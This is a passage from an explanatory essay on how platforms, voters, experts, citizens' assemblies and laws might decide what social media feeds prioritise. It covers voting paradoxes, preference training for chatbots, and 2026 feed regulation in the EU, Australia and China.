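Settling disagreements by vote, like bridging, requires somebody to make a choice, in this case how to count the votes. When the two invented communities counted equally, the flood guide ranked first, with an average approval of 0.61 against 0.575 for the attack on B's politicians. But A has 60% of the users. If every user counts equally, the attack's average rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65, while the guide's stays at 0.61, so the attack ranks first.

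The attack leads whenever A has more than about 55% of the weight. Weighting users equally lets A outvote B on everything, while weighting the two communities equally protects B but gives each of its members one and a half times as much influence as a member of A. The United States uses both methods, giving states seats in the House of Representatives according to population but two senators each.

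### Voting on goals

People could instead vote on what the feed is for. Suppose three equally large groups rate three possible goals out of ten.

| Group (invented) | Accuracy | Civility | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

If only the order of each group's preferences counts, two-thirds of users prefer accuracy to civility, two-thirds prefer civility to enjoyment, and two-thirds prefer enjoyment to accuracy. Whichever goal the platform adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. If users vote between two of the goals and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

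The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't fully escape the difficulty. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have |
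| Unanimity | If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group |
| Independence | The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two |
| No dictator | No single person's preferences always prevail |

Even given the theorem, some votes produce no cycle and some voting rules are better than others. Majority voting works well when there are only two options. With more options, it still avoids cycles if people agree on how to order them along a line, such as from least to most politics in a feed, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. In that case the middle voter's favourite wins. A feed can also divide its places between several goals, which is impossible in an election with one winner.

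Another way out is to use ratings as well as rankings. In the table, accuracy totals 19, civility 16 and enjoyment 11, so accuracy wins without a cycle. Adding up the ratings meets suitably restated versions of all four conditions, but only if a 10 from one group means as much as a 10 from another. A platform that judges a new ranking by its users' average survey score already makes this assumption. The assumption may be roughly true, but people can exaggerate once they know what the ratings are for. If group 3 gives enjoyment 10 and the other goals 0, enjoyment wins with 15 points to accuracy's 14 and civility's 13.

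### Preference training as a voting rule

Companies that train chatbots also combine the judgments of people who disagree, often without choosing a voting rule. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a score u to each answer so that

P(people prefer answer a to answer b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula assumes that everyone's choices come from a single set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when choices also depend on "hidden context", which is information missing from the model's data, such as who the rater is, the learned scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

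Roughly, fitting adjusts the scores until the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer received, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, so real training only approximates this result.

The Borda count fails Arrow's independence condition, which gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them Y, X, Z.

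| Answer (invented) | Comparisons won if everyone is honest | Comparisons won if the 40% put Z above X |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% |
| Y | 70% | 70% |
| Z | 0% | 20% |

The minority makes Y win by pretending to prefer Z, which nobody likes. Paid raters have little reason to coordinate like this, but political campaigners might if a platform trained its feed on volunteers' comparisons.

Honest comparisons can also mislead, because they don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it has an average benefit of 1.2, but the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover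 average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Preference training does rank answers correctly if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds the same kind of random variation to the benefit of every answer, but information about the Pell Grant matters more to some students than to others.

They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with no labels showing which standard had been used. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. For one version of the new method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the figure was 13.4%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was only slightly lower than the standard model's (66.2% instead of 68.2%).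 A feed could use such ranges to find posts that divide people. But judging posts by their worst plausible score would give a small group of unhappy users a near-veto.

Ge and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard training can break even the unanimity condition when a model's scores are weighted sums of an answer's features. The model can then rank one answer above another that everybody prefers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) divides the best achievable average satisfaction by the average that training delivers. In the worst case, this ratio is about twice as high for standard training as for a method that looks for a mixture of answers that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons.

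### The company as editor

The company usually chooses the rule at present, though none of this mathematics shows who should. There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to the company, which understands its own system and can respond to a crisis within hours. Newspaper editors don't poll readers before choosing a front page, and dissatisfied readers can buy another paper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a feed compiled according to a platform's own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. The Court left open whether this also applies to algorithms that respond only to how users behave.

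But leaving a social network is harder than changing newspapers, and a company may protect its own commercial or political interests. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily boosted high-quality publishers, one of the "break glass" measures it had spent months preparing. According to Roose and colleagues, two other measures its employees developed never got full approval.

One measure, called "correct the record", would have told users that they had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend it to other subjects. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed the extension because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared false news from right-wing websites. The other measure demoted "hate bait", posts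 that comply with the rules on hate speech but attract many hateful comments. Two people said the company limited it to groups after the policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that political concerns or falling use drove either decision. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than hoped, and that demoting pages for hate bait could punish publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents sabotage a page by filling it with abuse. The sabotage point is a good one, whatever the company's motive. A spokesman added that the newspaper's sources had no authority to make decisions. The sources were anonymous and Facebook had a reputation to protect, so it is hard to know how much politics influenced the decisions.

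A company may also be wrong to ignore such effects. A tool that mostly demotes one side's posts may be biased, or that side may be posting more falsehoods. Facebook could have asked raters from both parties to check a sample of the posts without seeing who published them. Requiring every measure to affect both sides equally would protect whichever side broke the standard more often.

### Experts and users

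Outside experts are better placed than users to say whether a claim about a vaccine is true or whether a stream of dieting videos is dangerous. They can also work without worrying about the company's revenue. However, a psychiatrist who knows how much harm the videos do has no special authority on how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent it. Experts may also share the assumptions of the company or government that chose them.

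Letting users vote would give the decision to the people who use the feed. Facebook tried this for changes to its governing documents. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88% of voters opposed the company's proposals, which included ending such votes. But only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and the result would have been binding only if 30% had. Facebook went ahead with the changes. The turnout rule was almost impossible to meet, but it is also hard to argue that fewer than one user in a thousand should decide for everyone else. People who didn't use the platform couldn't vote, however much its feed affected them.

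*WeBuildAI* (2019) reports a more detailed experiment, in which Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should allocate deliveries, partly by comparing pairs of cases. For every donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants gave staff 46% of the voting weight, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers concluded that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the process made the procedure and the allocation fairer.

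This is encouraging, because people don't have to vote on every case once their models can do it for them. But everyone involved wanted to get food to people who needed it. Communities A and B have less of a shared purpose, and they would probably argue over the voting weights as fiercely as over the posts.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A randomly chosen group can spend days on questions that most voters would consider for a minute. If the organisers draw its members from the whole population, it can include people who don't use the platform. Its members also don't need to win an election or please advertisers.

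Meta has tried this on an unusually large scale. In December 2022, its first global Community Forum, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries in small online groups. They discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality, questioned experts and answered surveys before and after. About 82% said Meta should use the format for future decisions. In a second forum in 2023, Meta asked 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about the principles chatbots should follow.

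These forums show that deliberation across many languages is practical, but neither was about what a feed should prioritise. Meta also chose the questions and kept the final decision, so it could have ignored any recommendation that would have cost it too much. A forum would have more power if a company had to follow its conclusions, or at least explain publicly why it rejected them.

AI may make such discussions easier to run. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the "Habermas Machine" in *Science*. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule uses these predictions to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

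The research involved 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample produced similar results. But the mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56% figure doesn't show that the machine would do better than professional mediators. Like bridging, the system can also favour a falsehood that everyone believes, because it selects statements for endorsement and doesn't check facts.

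### What the law requires in late 2026

A legislature's great advantage over all of these groups is that companies have to obey it. It can also protect people who never open the app, and stop a careful platform from losing users to a less scrupulous one. The main objection is that governments have their own interest in what people read, which is a more serious problem for some types of rule than for others.

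| Type of rule | Example | Who decides what is good |
|---|---|---|
| Requires disclosure | EU platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations | The platform |
| Demands a choice | Australians will be able to make accounts they follow their default feed | The user, from options the platform designs |
| Sets a floor | The largest EU platforms must assess and reduce serious risks | Authorities decide what is unacceptable, and the platform decides the rest |
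| Sets a target | Recommenders in China must promote mainstream values | The state |

The EU's Digital Services Act combines disclosure, user choice and minimum standards. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language their main ranking criteria and any options users have to change them. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, argue that platforms have interpreted this narrowly, as requiring them to make such options accessible if they exist but not to create them.

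Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but leaves much of the design to them. In its complaint about YouTube's version, EDRi also asks the company to stop nudging users back towards the settings it prefers.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets minimum requirements for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 requires these services to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that stem from their design, including their algorithms. The risks include harm to privacy, children's rights, free expression and media pluralism. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The services must also publish their assessments and independent audits, though they may remove confidential information.

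The Act doesn't say how much pluralism is enough, and a measure that reduces one risk may increase another. Demoting a misleading partisan site might protect public debate but reduce the range of media people see. A platform therefore still has to make many of the same judgments, but must explain them to a regulator that can disagree.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission went further by challenging engagement-based ranking itself. Its preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed concern "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they believe the harm comes from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They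 found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed didn't work, and that tapping "not interested" lost its effect after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. This goes beyond setting a minimum standard, because the Commission would be deciding which evidence of people's preferences TikTok uses. It would not be deciding what those preferences should be, or what TikTok should do when a user asks for dieting videos that could harm her. TikTok can still challenge the findings, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its annual global revenue if the Commission confirms them.

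The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that it would turn some existing guidelines on protecting minors into binding rules. The proposal, published on 17 September 2026, still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council (National Law Review, *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Unless the final rules are more specific, the word "solely" might let a platform comply by adding survey predictions with so little weight that the order of posts hardly changes.

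Australia has focused on the default feed. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. The law takes effect in a year, with maximum fines of A$109.2 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) plan, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows recommendations or the accounts they follow.

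Hutchinson (2026) overstates the plan in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* by calling it a switch to chronological defaults. Users can keep their recommendations, and GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines whose posts appear but not their order. A platform might therefore be able to rank those posts by predicted replies, although the minister has yet to make the detailed rules, which could prevent this.

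Most experts interviewed for The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred recommendations to be off by default, but thought this would have been more divisive and brought a fierce backlash from the companies. Asking everyone to choose is probably a reasonable compromise, because people don't have to find a hidden setting and those who like their recommendations can keep them.

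The law's safety duties are more controversial. Among other things, platforms must protect under-18s from material that promotes "hostile ideas about women and gender equality". Some free-speech advocates warned that authorities could interpret such categories broadly, according to *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026), and industry groups feared that platforms would remove too much to avoid fines. So a floor can also depend on a contested value. For example, some regulators might consider a religious community's defence of traditional roles for men and women hostile to equality, even if its members see it as an ordinary statement of faith.

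China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy". Chinese law also gives users a form of control that EU law doesn't require. According to Reviglio and Fabbri, platforms must let people select or remove the interest tags that the system has inferred about them, and users of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, can set how much each interest counts. Users can ask for more posts about restaurants and fewer about travel, but they have no say over which values the state wants everyone's feed to promote.
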